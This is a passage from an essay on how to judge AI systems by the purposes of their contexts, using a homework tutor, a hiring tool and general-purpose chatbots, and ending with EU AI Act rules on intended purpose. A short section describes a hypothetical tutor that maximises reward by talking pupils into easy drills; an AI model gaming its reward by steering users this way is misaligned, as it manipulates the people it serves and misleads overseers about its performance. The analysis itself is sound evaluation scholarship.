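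No survey can include everyone a system might affect. A deeper problem, which the political theorist Robert Goodin identified in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), is that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is. A clinic can start by surveying those who stand to lose most and add groups as it discovers effects on them. It should be especially wary of a list that contains only its customers and staff.

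The timing of the clinic's survey can change who is left to answer it. If eight of the ten harmed patients have moved to another clinic by then, 90 of the remaining 92 will approve, which is 98%. In METR's second experiment, the people who expected to benefit most from AI stayed away, so missing people can bias the results in either direction. An evaluator needs to list the affected people before the system is in use and follow up with those who leave.

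Some people would protect the losers by giving each of them a veto. In the original example, this would rightly stop the clinic from using the assistant as it is. But a veto would also let one person who loses 1 unit prevent 99 others from gaining 15 each. It favours whatever arrangement already exists, even a bad one, because nobody can veto leaving things as they are. People could also threaten to use their veto to get something else they want.

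A narrower veto could cover only serious losses, or matters that people have a right to decide for themselves, such as who may record them. Letting people opt out would often be enough. If the ten patients could ask the doctor to type their notes as before, they would lose nothing, and the total would rise from −60 to +90.

An applicant for a railway job can't escape the tool's effects by having a person read her application. The tool would still rank her competitors, and its errors could still keep her from getting the interview. To protect her, the rail operator would have to limit how much the tool may reduce any group's chances. It would also have to use its own records to check that the tool stays within that limit, because she will never see the ranking.

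## Can the goals of a context define good performance?

Judging a system by the purpose of the activity it is used for might protect a job applicant who never learns why nobody called her. A railway recruits controllers because it needs capable people to keep the trains running safely. A tool that ranks the most capable applicant fortieth fails to serve that purpose, even if everyone at the company likes it. If evaluators use the purpose as their standard, they can judge a system without depending on anyone's approval.

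The argument for this view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a tool good is to call it good of its kind or good for a purpose.
2. The context in which people use an AI system fixes its purpose.
3. So an AI system performs well in use to the extent that it serves the purpose of its context.

A hypothetical school wants an AI tutor to help pupils with their mathematics homework. The vendor offers one version that shows the full solution to any problem and another that gives only hints. The school randomly assigns some classes to each version and leaves the rest without a tutor. Its teachers set homework mainly to find out who is falling behind, so the school records how many struggling pupils they identify from it.

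| After one term | No tutor | Full solutions | Hints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average homework grade | 62 | 84 | 75 |
| Average score on a later test without the tutor | 60 | 52 | 66 |
| Struggling pupils whom teachers identified from homework | 70% | 20% | 45% |

Full solutions are best for grades, hints for later unaided work, and no tutor for the teachers' own aim. In the Turkish trial, too, the tool that gave answers improved students' performance during practice but lowered their later test scores.

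### What "good" means for a tool

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach supports the first premise by comparing two sorts of adjective. Calling something a "red car" states two facts, that it is red and that it is a car. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, you can combine what you each see to learn that it is a red car. You can't learn that something is a good car this way, because nobody can see that it is good without knowing what it is. "Small" works like "good", since a small elephant is not a small animal. Geach concludes that nothing is simply good or bad, and that "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so".

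Geach argues that "good" has a definite meaning even though good knives and good stomachs have almost nothing in common. He compares it to squaring in arithmetic. Each number has exactly one square, even though we can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number. Similarly, once we know what a thing is, we know what would make it a good one, even though no single description fits all good things. An evaluator can therefore use different measures for a tutor and a note-taking assistant without changing what she means by "good".

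Geach also denies that calling something good is mainly a way of recommending it. Someone who understands cricket but cares nothing for it can still describe what makes a pitch good for batting. If Geach is right, then once we know what a tutor is for, whether it is good is a matter of fact, and its users can be wrong about it. But we do need to know its purpose. In Geach's example, people who don't know that hygrometers are for measuring humidity don't yet know what "a good hygrometer" means.

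Judith Jarvis Thomson develops the idea in *Normativity* (2008). She calls a kind "goodness-fixing" if being a thing of that kind itself sets the standard for being a good one. Toasters are such a kind, because anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does. Pebbles are not a goodness-fixing kind, so when a pebble is good for skimming across a pond, the standard comes from the use. In *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good*, Thomson stresses that there are many ways of being good, including being good at an activity, as a dancer can be good at dancing.

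"Homework tutor" combines two kinds of system with different standards. A good homework machine produces correct answers, while a good tutor leaves the pupil able to manage without it. The version that shows full solutions is a good homework machine but a bad tutor, whatever the vendor calls it. Under the first premise, the school must ask what the system is supposed to be good as, but the premise doesn't supply the answer.

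Some philosophers reject Geach's general claim. A person can call a landmine bad while admitting that it is an excellent landmine, and she seems to mean that it is bad in itself. Geach could reply that she is really judging the act of making or laying it. This dispute is unresolved, but the argument about AI systems needs only the narrower claim that we judge how well a tool performs by its kind or purpose, as we do when we call the landmine excellent.

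### Where a system's purpose comes from

Work on privacy supports the second premise. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Helen Nissenbaum (2015) explains her theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that a flow of personal information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its context. These norms concern who sends and receives the information, whom it is about, what type it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient expects her doctor to describe her symptoms to a specialist but not to her employer.

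Nissenbaum uses "context" to mean a social sphere, such as education, health care or family life, with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. In a text for Ars Electronica, an arts and technology festival, she imagines a visitor from outer space who reports on everything people do in a hospital. His audience would not understand the report until he explained that hospitals exist to relieve illness and promote health.

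Nissenbaum was responding to a privacy principle that the White House published in 2012. It said companies should use personal data in ways that respect the context in which people provided it. Companies and regulators interpreted "context" in several ways, and the four main interpretations she discusses would each set a different standard for the tutor.

| Meaning of "context" | What would set the standard for the tutor |
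|---|---|
| Technology | Whatever the software makes possible |
| Business model | Whatever makes the vendor money, such as minutes of use |
| Industry | The usual practice of educational software companies |
| Social sphere | The purposes of education |

She argues for the last reading because the others let the standard depend too much on the companies it is meant to restrain. For instance, if the business model defines the context, anything the vendor finds profitable is acceptable by definition.

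Purposes play a smaller role in Nissenbaum's account than in the argument. When a new technology changes how information flows, she would first examine the costs and benefits for those affected, then general moral and political values such as fairness, and finally the purposes and values of the particular context. The argument extends her account from information to everything a system does and makes the purpose of the context the only standard.

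*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that broader claim. AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, which they commonly treat as preferences for the system to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that each system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When people compare a chatbot's answers for its training, developers ask them which one follows the instructions better or is less harmful, not which would be best for the user's life as a whole. The people comparing answers are therefore judging what the paper calls "goodness-of-a-kind", which is Geach's idea applied to training data.

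On this view, a pupil's wish to have his homework finished for him doesn't determine what a tutor should do, because finishing homework isn't what tutors are for. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also list solving mathematics homework among the narrow contexts where people usually know how to weigh one value against another, such as correctness against length. That is true for someone who only wants the problem solved, but the school has to weigh grades, learning and the teachers' need for information, and it's much less obvious how to do that.

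### A tool that serves a bad goal well

Suppose a fraudulent call centre uses an AI system to phone pensioners, pose as their banks and talk them out of their savings. If the goals of a context define good performance, the system performs well when it steals a lot of money. By the same argument, the tutor that shows full solutions would perform well for a company that sells finished homework for pupils to hand in as their own.

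Geach would accept this result. He says he can call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without commending him, although a commando leader might want to hire such a man for a special job. He also explains why this doesn't excuse the burglar. A chess move is a human act, but a good chess move need not be a good human act. For example, a player acts badly if he stays to make a brilliant move while his child calls for help in the next room.

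Defenders of the argument can therefore separate whether a system performs well from whether it should be deployed. The fraudulent call centre system does its job well, but nobody should give it that job, and better performance would be a reason to shut it down sooner. This reply is sound, but it makes the conclusion much less useful than it first appeared, because a deployer who shows that a system serves its goal must still show that the goal is worth serving.

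Another reply is to add constraints that hold in every context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a good assistant promotes its user's interests only within limits, and may refuse a request to harm someone. The school could forbid any tutor from misleading pupils about their progress or selling their data, even if the sale would pay for better lessons.

Anyone who accepts such constraints concedes that part of the standard comes from outside the context, and must also say which constraints apply and how strict they are. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, complains that Nissenbaum lists freedom, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth among her general values without saying which matters most. He thinks a fair-minded judge who had to apply them could defend either verdict in most cases. A few definite prohibitions would be easier to apply than a long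 list of values, but they would allow many poor goals. For example, a school could aim only to beat its neighbour's average grade without deceiving or injuring anyone.

### Several good goals at once

The school's own goals conflict even though none of them is wrongful. It wants pupils to learn and to get good grades, and it also wants orderly classrooms and costs it can afford. To rank the two versions of the tutor on grades and learning alone, it could give homework grades a weight $w$ and the later test a weight $1-w$. Full solutions would then come out ahead if

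$$84w + 52(1-w) > 75w + 66(1-w),$$

which is true when $w$ is greater than about 0.61. Nothing in the idea of education tells the school whether the right weight is 0.5 or 0.7.

The purpose of education helps with part of this problem, because homework grades are supposed to show what pupils can do, and a grade of 84 for work that the tutor did is poor evidence of that. A pupil who needs high grades to get into university still has a real interest in getting such a grade, but the school has little reason to count it as an educational success.

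Once grades are excluded, full solutions do worst on both remaining measures, so the school can reject that version without choosing any weights. Choosing between hints and no tutor does require weights. Hints raise the later test score from 60 to 66, but teachers identify 45% of struggling pupils instead of 70%. Education includes both teaching pupils and noticing who needs help, but the school can't tell from that purpose how many test points are worth one overlooked child. Adding the tutor's price or its effect on classroom order would make the choice harder.

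A defender of the argument can accept that the goals of a context sometimes give only a partial ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar argument about human values in general: people may have no settled preference between two options that realise different values, and an AI system shouldn't act as if they had one. An evaluator can likewise report that a tutor that gives hints is better for one goal and having no tutor is better for another. The school still has to choose, but it will know that the results don't show which option is better overall.

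### What the deployer wants and what the practice is for

Now suppose the head teacher bought the tutor to raise the school's average homework grade, which the local authority publishes. If the deployer's stated goal sets the standard, the version that gives full solutions performs best. A deployer could also get almost any system to pass by choosing a goal the system already meets.

Privacy law has a similar weakness. As Nissenbaum explains, many privacy codes require a company to state why it collects data and to use the data only for that purpose. Unless the codes also restrict which purposes are legitimate, a company can state whatever purpose suits it. The remaining protections then offer little, because the purpose determines how much data is too much and how securely it must be kept.

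One remedy is to let the practice determine the goal. People teach mathematics so that others can do it, and a head teacher can't change this by announcing that the aim is a higher average grade. Nissenbaum thinks experts in a field are best placed to say what its norms are, and in a school those experts would be the teachers.

People may describe the same practice in different ways, as Diamantis shows with the example of Google. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a public library, where staff keep borrowers' records confidential. Google might reply that its users are customers, or that it sells advertisers access to them. Advertisers and website owners could each describe the setting differently again. Even the library comparison has consequences that a defender of privacy would not want. Diamantis had to show his driving licence when he took his son to get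 a library card, so if library norms apply, Google could demand identification before every search.

The tutor's vendor could similarly describe its pupils as customers and say the purpose is to satisfy them. Parents might think homework is for getting into university. Diamantis expects vague standards to favour whichever side can pay for better lawyers and experts, which in a dispute over a tutor would probably be the vendor. In his article he predicts how courts would behave rather than studying decided cases, and he doesn't claim that other theories of privacy would do better.

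Letting the practice set the goal also gives authority to practices that may be unjust. Canada's residential schools set out to make Indigenous children give up their languages. An AI tutor that spoke only English and corrected children whenever they used another language would have served that goal well. Using the practice's goal stops a deployer from inventing its own test, but people outside the practice must still be able to criticise that goal.

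### How widely to draw the context

The tutor's purpose also depends on how much of the setting an evaluator includes. If the context is one pupil's evening, the goal is to finish the exercise correctly, and the version with full solutions is best. If the context is a year of mathematics, the goal is to be able to solve problems alone, and hints are better. If it is the work of the whole class and its teacher, the evaluator must also consider the struggling pupils. All these contexts exist at once, so the evaluator can't tell which is the real one just by looking.

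A narrow context gives a clear standard that may not matter much. An evaluator could draw it so tightly around the product that success would mean doing whatever the product does. A very wide context gives a standard that matters but is unclear. Almost everyone agrees that education should help children to live well, but this goal is little help to a school deciding about hints. A description of the context can even be too broad to provide any standard. Geach makes this point about the word "event". He says that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good or bad event.

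A reasonable rule is to widen the context until it includes the reason people do the activity. Pupils do a homework problem to learn the method and to show the teacher, who already has the answer, whether they have understood it. A standard that counts only correct answers leaves out both purposes. An engineer calculating the load on a bridge does need the correct answer, so the same software, giving the same full solutions, could be an excellent tool for that work.

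The rule doesn't include a stopping point. Pupils learn algebra partly to pass examinations, and they take examinations partly to find work. If the evaluator goes that far, she also has to consider competition between pupils, since the tutor can't get every pupil into the same university. The school might stop at what a mathematics course can reasonably affect. That would be a sensible choice, but people who choose to stop elsewhere may reach a different verdict from the same results.

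### A system that changes its own test

After a few years with the tutor, the school might redefine mathematics as solving problems with AI and drop its unaided tests. The version with full solutions would then do very well, although it would be no better than before. Alexandra Prégent raises this problem for Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025). She argues that the theory can't assess a technology that severely disrupts a context's norms and values, because those are the standards it uses to judge the technology.

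A change of goal can also be an improvement. Nissenbaum gives the example of wiretapping. The US Supreme Court held in 1928 that the Constitution did not protect people against it, and reversed that position in 1967. By then, people conducted much of their social life by telephone, which she thinks is why the court was right to change. Adults may one day have so little need for unaided algebra that the school should teach something else. But pupils' success under the new goal can't show that the goal is better. The school would need other reasons, such as evidence about how adults use mathematics and whether they can still tell when an AI system's answer is wrong.

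The change may be so gradual that nobody decides on it. According to Diamantis, contextual integrity resists sudden changes fairly well, but a company can move in small steps and let people's expectations adjust after each one. Suppose the school accepts any update to the hints version that lowers pupils' average unaided score by no more than two points. Five updates that each lower the average by two points would all pass, but together they would take it from 66 to 56, below the 60 that pupils score with no tutor. The school can prevent this by comparing every version with the original, or with scores without a tutor. But a fixed comparison would hold the tutor to the old goal even after the school has found a good reason to change it.

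A system may also alter which task it is judged on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system that receives a reward $R(s,c)$ depending on the state of the world $s$ and the context $c$, such as the user's current instruction. If it maximises its total reward over time,

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t),$$

it has an incentive to get into contexts where rewards are easy to earn and to remain there. Suppose the tutor earns 0.4 for a session on proofs and 0.9 for a session of simple drills. Ten sessions on proofs would earn it 4. If it talks the pupil into doing drills for five of them, it earns 6.5 without having become better at teaching either.

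They suggest that such a system should have no preference between sequences of contexts. It would try to do well at whatever task the user set but would have no reason to prefer drills to proofs. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems at scale. Evaluators can apply the idea more easily by having the teacher choose the tasks and comparing tutors only on the same sequence of tasks.

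### Choosing the goal fairly

People who disagree about the goal could settle it by a fair procedure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that stakeholders negotiate the standards for each role that AI systems play. An agreement might be fair because everyone gains compared with a fair starting point, or because each person receives a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open which is right, but they argue that people will agree more easily on standards for one kind of system than on a single scale for ranking every consequence.

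At the school, a council of teachers, pupils and parents might decide that unaided learning matters most and that teachers must still be able to see who is struggling. The council could allow the hints version if pupils do one piece of homework a week without it. The school would then test whether this restores the teachers' 70%.

The council members may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest relying on what people would agree to if they negotiated. This saves time, but somebody has to guess the outcome, and a head teacher may guess that everyone would agree with her. They also point out that when a system hardly affects other people, each person can use one that suits him. But even a family's choice about homework can affect others. If one family chooses full solutions, their child's grades rise compared with those of his classmates, and his teacher can no longer tell what he understands.

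A procedure that starts out fair can also become unfair. Diamantis warns that a company that loses a privacy case can adjust its practice slightly and try again, while an individual who loses has little chance of reopening the matter. A tutoring company could likewise offer the council a new version every term. Parents would need a comparable right to ask for a new decision about a tutor the school already uses.

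This reply is a larger concession than the others. If the council has to choose the goal, the context alone did not fix it. The standard for a fair choice doesn't come from the context either, since most people would think it unfair to exclude pupils from the council even at a school that had always excluded them. And a fair council can still choose badly, as patients could in a fair vote on the clinic's assistant.

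### The version of the claim that survives

The first premise holds for tools, but the second is false as it stands. A context contains several goals, some of them bad, and people have to decide which ones count and how far the context extends. A conditional version of the claim holds. Given a goal, an AI system performs well to the extent that it serves that goal better than the alternative would. This is true even of the fraudulent call centre. Good performance is a reason to deploy a system only if the goal includes the point of the activity, the people concerned have had a fair say in choosing that goal, and the system respects limits that apply everywhere. The deployer should also settle the goal before the system can influence it.

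Even this modest conditional claim changes how the school should read a benchmark. A solution with the wrong sign is wrong whatever the goal, so an accuracy test can measure how often the tutor makes mistakes without reference to the school, but it can't show whether more correct solutions would be an improvement. If the goal is unaided learning, the school can say that the version that gives full solutions performs badly as a tutor, even if it scores well for accuracy.

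## Can a general-purpose system be judged this way?

The school could test its tutor because it knew, at least roughly, what the tutor was for. The model behind that tutor may also draft a lawyer's letters, suggest recipes and tell someone whether a rash needs a doctor. A *general-purpose system* is one that its developer offers for many uses without listing them in advance. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is the most familiar example. No single contextual goal covers all these uses, and nobody can list them all.

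Many uses also appear only after release. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that requests involving pictures and other media rose from 2% of messages to just over 7% in a year, with a spike after OpenAI added new ways to generate images. An evaluator who listed contexts of use at the start of that year might have left these requests out.

### A product with no standard operating conditions

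Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term *generality debt* for what builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about engineering, science or society. They model the term on technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by taking shortcuts. A developer who releases one chatbot for everyone can leave thousands of schools to decide whether it should give pupils full solutions or hints, perhaps after the pupils have got used to full solutions.

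Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning and point out that most papers never define the word, even when their argument depends on it. A system may count as general because it performs many tasks that its developers chose, because its developers could train it for any task, or because it accepts problems stated in a general language. A system can be general in one sense but not in another, so a school can't determine from the word alone whether the system can teach fractions.

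They also take up an argument that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published in 2024. Engineers test a product under its *standard operating conditions*. For example, a lift manufacturer states a maximum load, and an inspector checks that the brakes work at loads up to that limit. If a company advertises a system as able to learn and act in any environment, an inspector has no stated conditions to test it under. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can appropriately test such undefined systems for safety. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the two want researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope.

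This argument works against a system that is supposed to do anything anywhere, but today's chatbots are less extreme. Their developers can see what people use them for, and can test those uses even if nobody planned them. A laptop has no fixed purpose either, and engineers can still test its battery for fire risk. However, that risk hardly depends on what the owner is typing, whereas the harm from a chatbot's wrong answer depends mostly on what the user asked and what they do next. Tests that ignore how a system is used therefore miss much more of the danger with a chatbot than with a laptop.

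### One total for many uses

An evaluator could judge the system separately in each context and add up the results. If $v(s,c)$ is the value of system $s$ in context $c$, and $w_c$ is the weight of that context, the total is

$$V(s) = \sum_c w_c\, v(s,c), \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1.$$

Suppose evaluators have scored two systems, X and Y, from 0 to 1 in three contexts: tutoring, drafting and symptom advice. An office gives these contexts weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and a school gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

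| | Tutoring | Drafting | Symptom advice | Total, office weights | Total, school weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Y is better for the office and X for the school, although the scores in each context are the same for both. X is ahead by 0.3 in tutoring and behind by 0.2 in each of the other contexts. If $w_T$ is the weight of tutoring, X has the higher total when

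$$0.3\,w_T > 0.2\,(1-w_T),$$

which is true when $w_T$ is greater than 0.4. Anyone who can choose the weights can therefore choose the winner, and each developer will know which weights favour its own product.

Stretching a scale has the same effect on the ranking as raising a weight, so choosing the scale is not a purely technical matter. The sum treats a tenth of a point in tutoring as equal to a tenth of a point in symptom advice, although one might come from pupils' test results and the other from doctors' ratings. If evaluators tripled every tutoring score by changing the units, X would win even with the office's weights.

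Many people don't need a total across uses. A school that wants only a tutor can look at the tutoring results and ignore the rest. But an employer that buys one assistant for all its staff has to compare gains in one use with losses in another, and so does a developer that replaces an old model with a new one for all users at once.

### Should weights follow frequency, stakes or fairness?

If contexts are weighted by *frequency*, each counts in proportion to how much people use the system for it. But what people use a system for depends partly on what it does well. Suppose X's users mostly want tutoring and use it in the school's proportions, while Y's users mostly want drafting and use it in the office's proportions. Weighted by its own usage, X scores 0.65 and Y scores 0.63. X's users would get only 0.55 from Y, and Y's users only 0.53 from X, so each group has chosen the right system for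 itself, but the similar scores don't show this. Weighting by frequency can also hide failures. If people try X for symptom advice, find it useless and stop asking, its worst result will count for less.

Weights can also reflect the stakes, since bad advice about chest pain may lead to a death, while a clumsy email seldom matters much. An evaluator can multiply each frequency by the importance of a typical use and rescale the results so that they add up to one. With the school's frequencies, Y overtakes X if symptom advice is more than six times as important per use as tutoring or drafting. If it is twenty times as important, X scores 0.36 and Y scores 0.45. But someone has to choose that number by judging how bad an illness is compared with a failed exam.

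*Fairness* requires attention to people whom an evaluator using either of these methods can overlook. If 1% of those who ask about symptoms write in Somali, terrible advice for them will hardly change the total. An evaluator could instead judge each system by its worst context, which favours Y by 0.4 to 0.2. This protects the people a system serves worst, but it lets a trivial use decide the result if, for example, both systems are worst at writing limericks in Latin.

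Even when every context gets equal weight, the result depends on how the evaluator divides up the contexts. With the three contexts in the table, Y leads by 0.53 to 0.50. If the evaluator splits tutoring into mathematics, science and languages, and each system keeps its tutoring score in all three, X leads by 0.62 to 0.52.

When a developer is deciding whether to release an update, it makes sense to weight each context of use by both its frequency and its stakes, because common uses and dangerous ones both deserve attention. The developer should also publish the results for each context and each group of users, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

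### What usage data can supply

Developers publish enough data to estimate roughly how common different uses are. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages into 24 categories. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages over the year to June 2025, and writing of all kinds made up about 24% by the end of that year-long period. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figures, which show that more than 5% of messages are about health care.

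If we scale these three shares to add up to one and use them as weights, X scores 0.54 and Y scores 0.61. But the three contexts cover only about 39% of messages. If X scored 0.05 higher than Y on average across the other 61%, X would have the higher overall score.

Testing a few more contexts wouldn't solve this problem, because the remaining uses are so varied. Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different work tasks in a sample of conversations with its chatbot Claude, and the ten most common made up only 24% of the sample.

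The frequencies of different uses also keep changing. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because some students were on holiday. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. An evaluator could therefore rank two systems differently on a Tuesday and a Sunday, even if neither had changed. New features also change how people use a system. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media requests reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026.

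Usage data can also leave out the people who matter most in a particular context. Chatterji and colleagues excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, so their figure for tutoring omits many of the pupils a school would care about. They also excluded people who weren't logged in or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends to September 2026, but still covers only personal accounts and probably understates business and technical uses. It also understates education, because the consumer data exclude ChatGPT's education products (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, 2026).

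Conversation logs are a poor guide to what is at stake. Anthropic matches each work conversation to an occupation and uses the occupation's typical wage as a sign of how valuable the work is. In general, conversations about better-paid work involve more text. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, while conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as much text. A question about whether two drugs are safe together can be short but vital. The wage measure also doesn't apply to conversations outside work, such as when a parent asks about a child's fever.

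The most serious gap is that logs record what people asked for but not what happened to them afterwards. Evaluators can use logs to help estimate the weights $w_c$, but they need trials to estimate the values $v(s,c)$. Anthropic has begun to link usage to a survey, which partly addresses the gap. Of about 9,700 respondents, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated whole tasks to Claude said so about as often as others. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skill. The sample is also unusual because only 12% of respondents were women.

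### Testing kinds of use and setting minimum standards

Evaluators can reduce the number of trials by testing groups of similar uses. Liao and Xiao define a "use case" as the way people use a model across a cluster of applications, and want researchers to identify typical use cases by studying what people do. They suggest judging the resulting classification by whether it covers the known uses, helps people discover new ones and lets evaluators say precisely what they are testing. They also describe a framework from explainable AI research that classifies people by how much they know and what they want an explanation for.

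Classifying uses by topic is easy but can group very different uses together. OpenAI's single category for health, fitness, beauty and self-care would put chest pain with skincare. It would be better to classify uses by whether the user can spot a mistake, how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone else checks the answer. Merali's translators could recognise a bad sentence, but the Oxford participants often failed to pick out the right diagnosis, so results from one group are a poor guide to the other even if both use the same chatbot.

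An evaluator can check a cluster by testing several uses within it. If a system scores 0.45, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.55 on four of them, it will probably score about 0.5 on a fifth. If it scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but is a poor predictor of the next score. The evaluator should then divide the cluster differently. Broad clusters also make each test less realistic. A trial of "advice for beginners" can't reproduce the waiting times at a particular clinic or the deadlines at a particular school.

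Some requirements can apply to every use. A developer could require a score of at least 0.3 in every context it tests, and X would fail because of its symptom advice. Unlike a weighted sum, a minimum score doesn't let good tutoring make up for dangerous medical advice. The developer could then improve the advice or have X refuse to give any. Refusing isn't necessarily safe, because its effect depends on what people do instead. Axios notes that some people use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves or manage their care when they have little access to doctors. If X refuses, they may see a nurse, ask a worse chatbot or do nothing.

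A developer can't test whether a system reaches a minimum score in contexts that nobody has thought of. For those contexts, the developer has to set standards for behaviour that matters almost everywhere, such as admitting uncertainty and not inventing sources. These standards can rule out some bad systems, but meeting them doesn't show that a system will help anyone. Severe misuse needs separate treatment because a developer has to act before the harm is observed.

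### Carrying a result to a new setting

A trial in one setting can sometimes help predict the result in another. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie warn against moving too quickly from "it worked there" to "it will work here". Small classes raised test scores in a randomised experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s. When California reduced class sizes statewide in the 1990s, it had too few classrooms and qualified teachers, and the results were disappointing. Cartwright and Hardie call the conditions that a policy needs in order to work *support factors*.

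Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a mathematical theory of the problem in *External Validity* (2014). In the simplest case, the two settings differ in how common some characteristic $z$ is, but the effect for people with a given value of $z$ is the same in both. If $\tau(z)$ is that effect and $P^*(z)$ is the share of people with that value in the new setting, the predicted average effect there is

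$$\tau^* = \sum_z \tau(z)\,P^*(z).$$

In the school's trial, the version of the tutor that gives hints raised the average score on the later test from 60 to 66. Suppose that the 80% of pupils who already knew the basics gained 8 points, while the other 20% lost 2 points because they couldn't follow the hints. The average gain is then 6 points. At another school, where only 30% of pupils know the basics, the predicted gain is

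$$0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times (-2) = 1 \text{ point}.$$

The second school might reasonably decide that one point isn't worth the price, even though the first school's trial was a clear success. But the prediction assumes that knowledge of the basics is the only relevant difference between the schools. If pupils at the second school also use another chatbot that gives full solutions, the hints may have no effect. Pearl and Bareinboim would have evaluators draw a diagram of the causes, mark where the settings might differ, and work out whether the available data are enough to make a prediction. Sometimes they aren't, and the evaluator needs new data from the second school.

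With this approach, a developer could report that hints help pupils who know the basics and can't easily get full solutions elsewhere, instead of saying that the tutor "improves learning". Schools can then check whether their own pupils meet those conditions. Such predictions are harder to make for an open chatbot, because the developer usually doesn't know how much algebra the person asking has already learned. A new model may also change $\tau(z)$ itself, for example by giving hints that weaker pupils can follow.

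### What developers and deployers should each do

If results depend on the setting, the developer can't do all the testing. It can measure how often the model makes each kind of error, whether it invents facts, and how its answers change from one version to the next. The deployer can decide what it wants to achieve, compare the system with the realistic alternative, and find out what happens to the people affected. Liao and Xiao want developers to also make sure their models work well in a wide range of uses, explain the limitations and risks of each, and enforce rules on how people may use the models.

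Each side needs the other's records, as the vendor and the clinic did with the note-taking assistant. The division also makes it easy to avoid blame, since a developer can say the deployer chose the use and a deployer can say it relied on the developer's tests. A contract can reduce this problem by stating who tests what and who must act on a bad result.

People who use a chatbot at home deal directly with the developer, without a school or clinic in between. Axios reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. These users can't organise a trial, so only OpenAI can evaluate this use across the whole service. A developer in that position should take on a deployer's duties, at least for the most common and most serious direct uses. It could offer a new version to a random half of the users who agree to take part, then ask all the participants some weeks later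 whether they saw a doctor and how they are.

### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to some systems according to their *intended purpose*. As the law firm Freshfields explains, Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific setting and conditions. The definition relies on what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is broadly the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

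Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. The rail operator's hiring tool would be high-risk, but a chatbot that drafts letters normally would not.

The provider of a general-purpose system could try to avoid the stricter rules by describing its purpose vaguely. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder. According to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*, a provider must describe the system's potential uses consistently in all its materials. Freshfields adds that a provider can't escape the rules merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.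 EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the guidelines are not binding and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

A deployer can also change a system's purpose. Suppose the rail operator uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants instead of the hiring tool. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* notes that under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose to a listed high-risk use becomes its provider. The operator would then have a provider's duties for a system whose model it can't inspect.

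Separate rules for general-purpose *models* deal with part of that difficulty by imposing duties that don't depend on any particular use. A model's developer must document it and give companies that build on it the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks.

The EU postponed many of the high-risk rules in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The dates below come from CMS (2026), National Law Review and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

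| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for models therefore already apply, but the main duties for high-risk uses do not yet. Those duties will include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. A provider could fulfil all of them with a hiring tool that neither saves time nor finds better controllers. Under the law, a system's purpose determines how much care the provider must take, but the provider doesn't have to give evidence that the system achieves that purpose better than the alternative.

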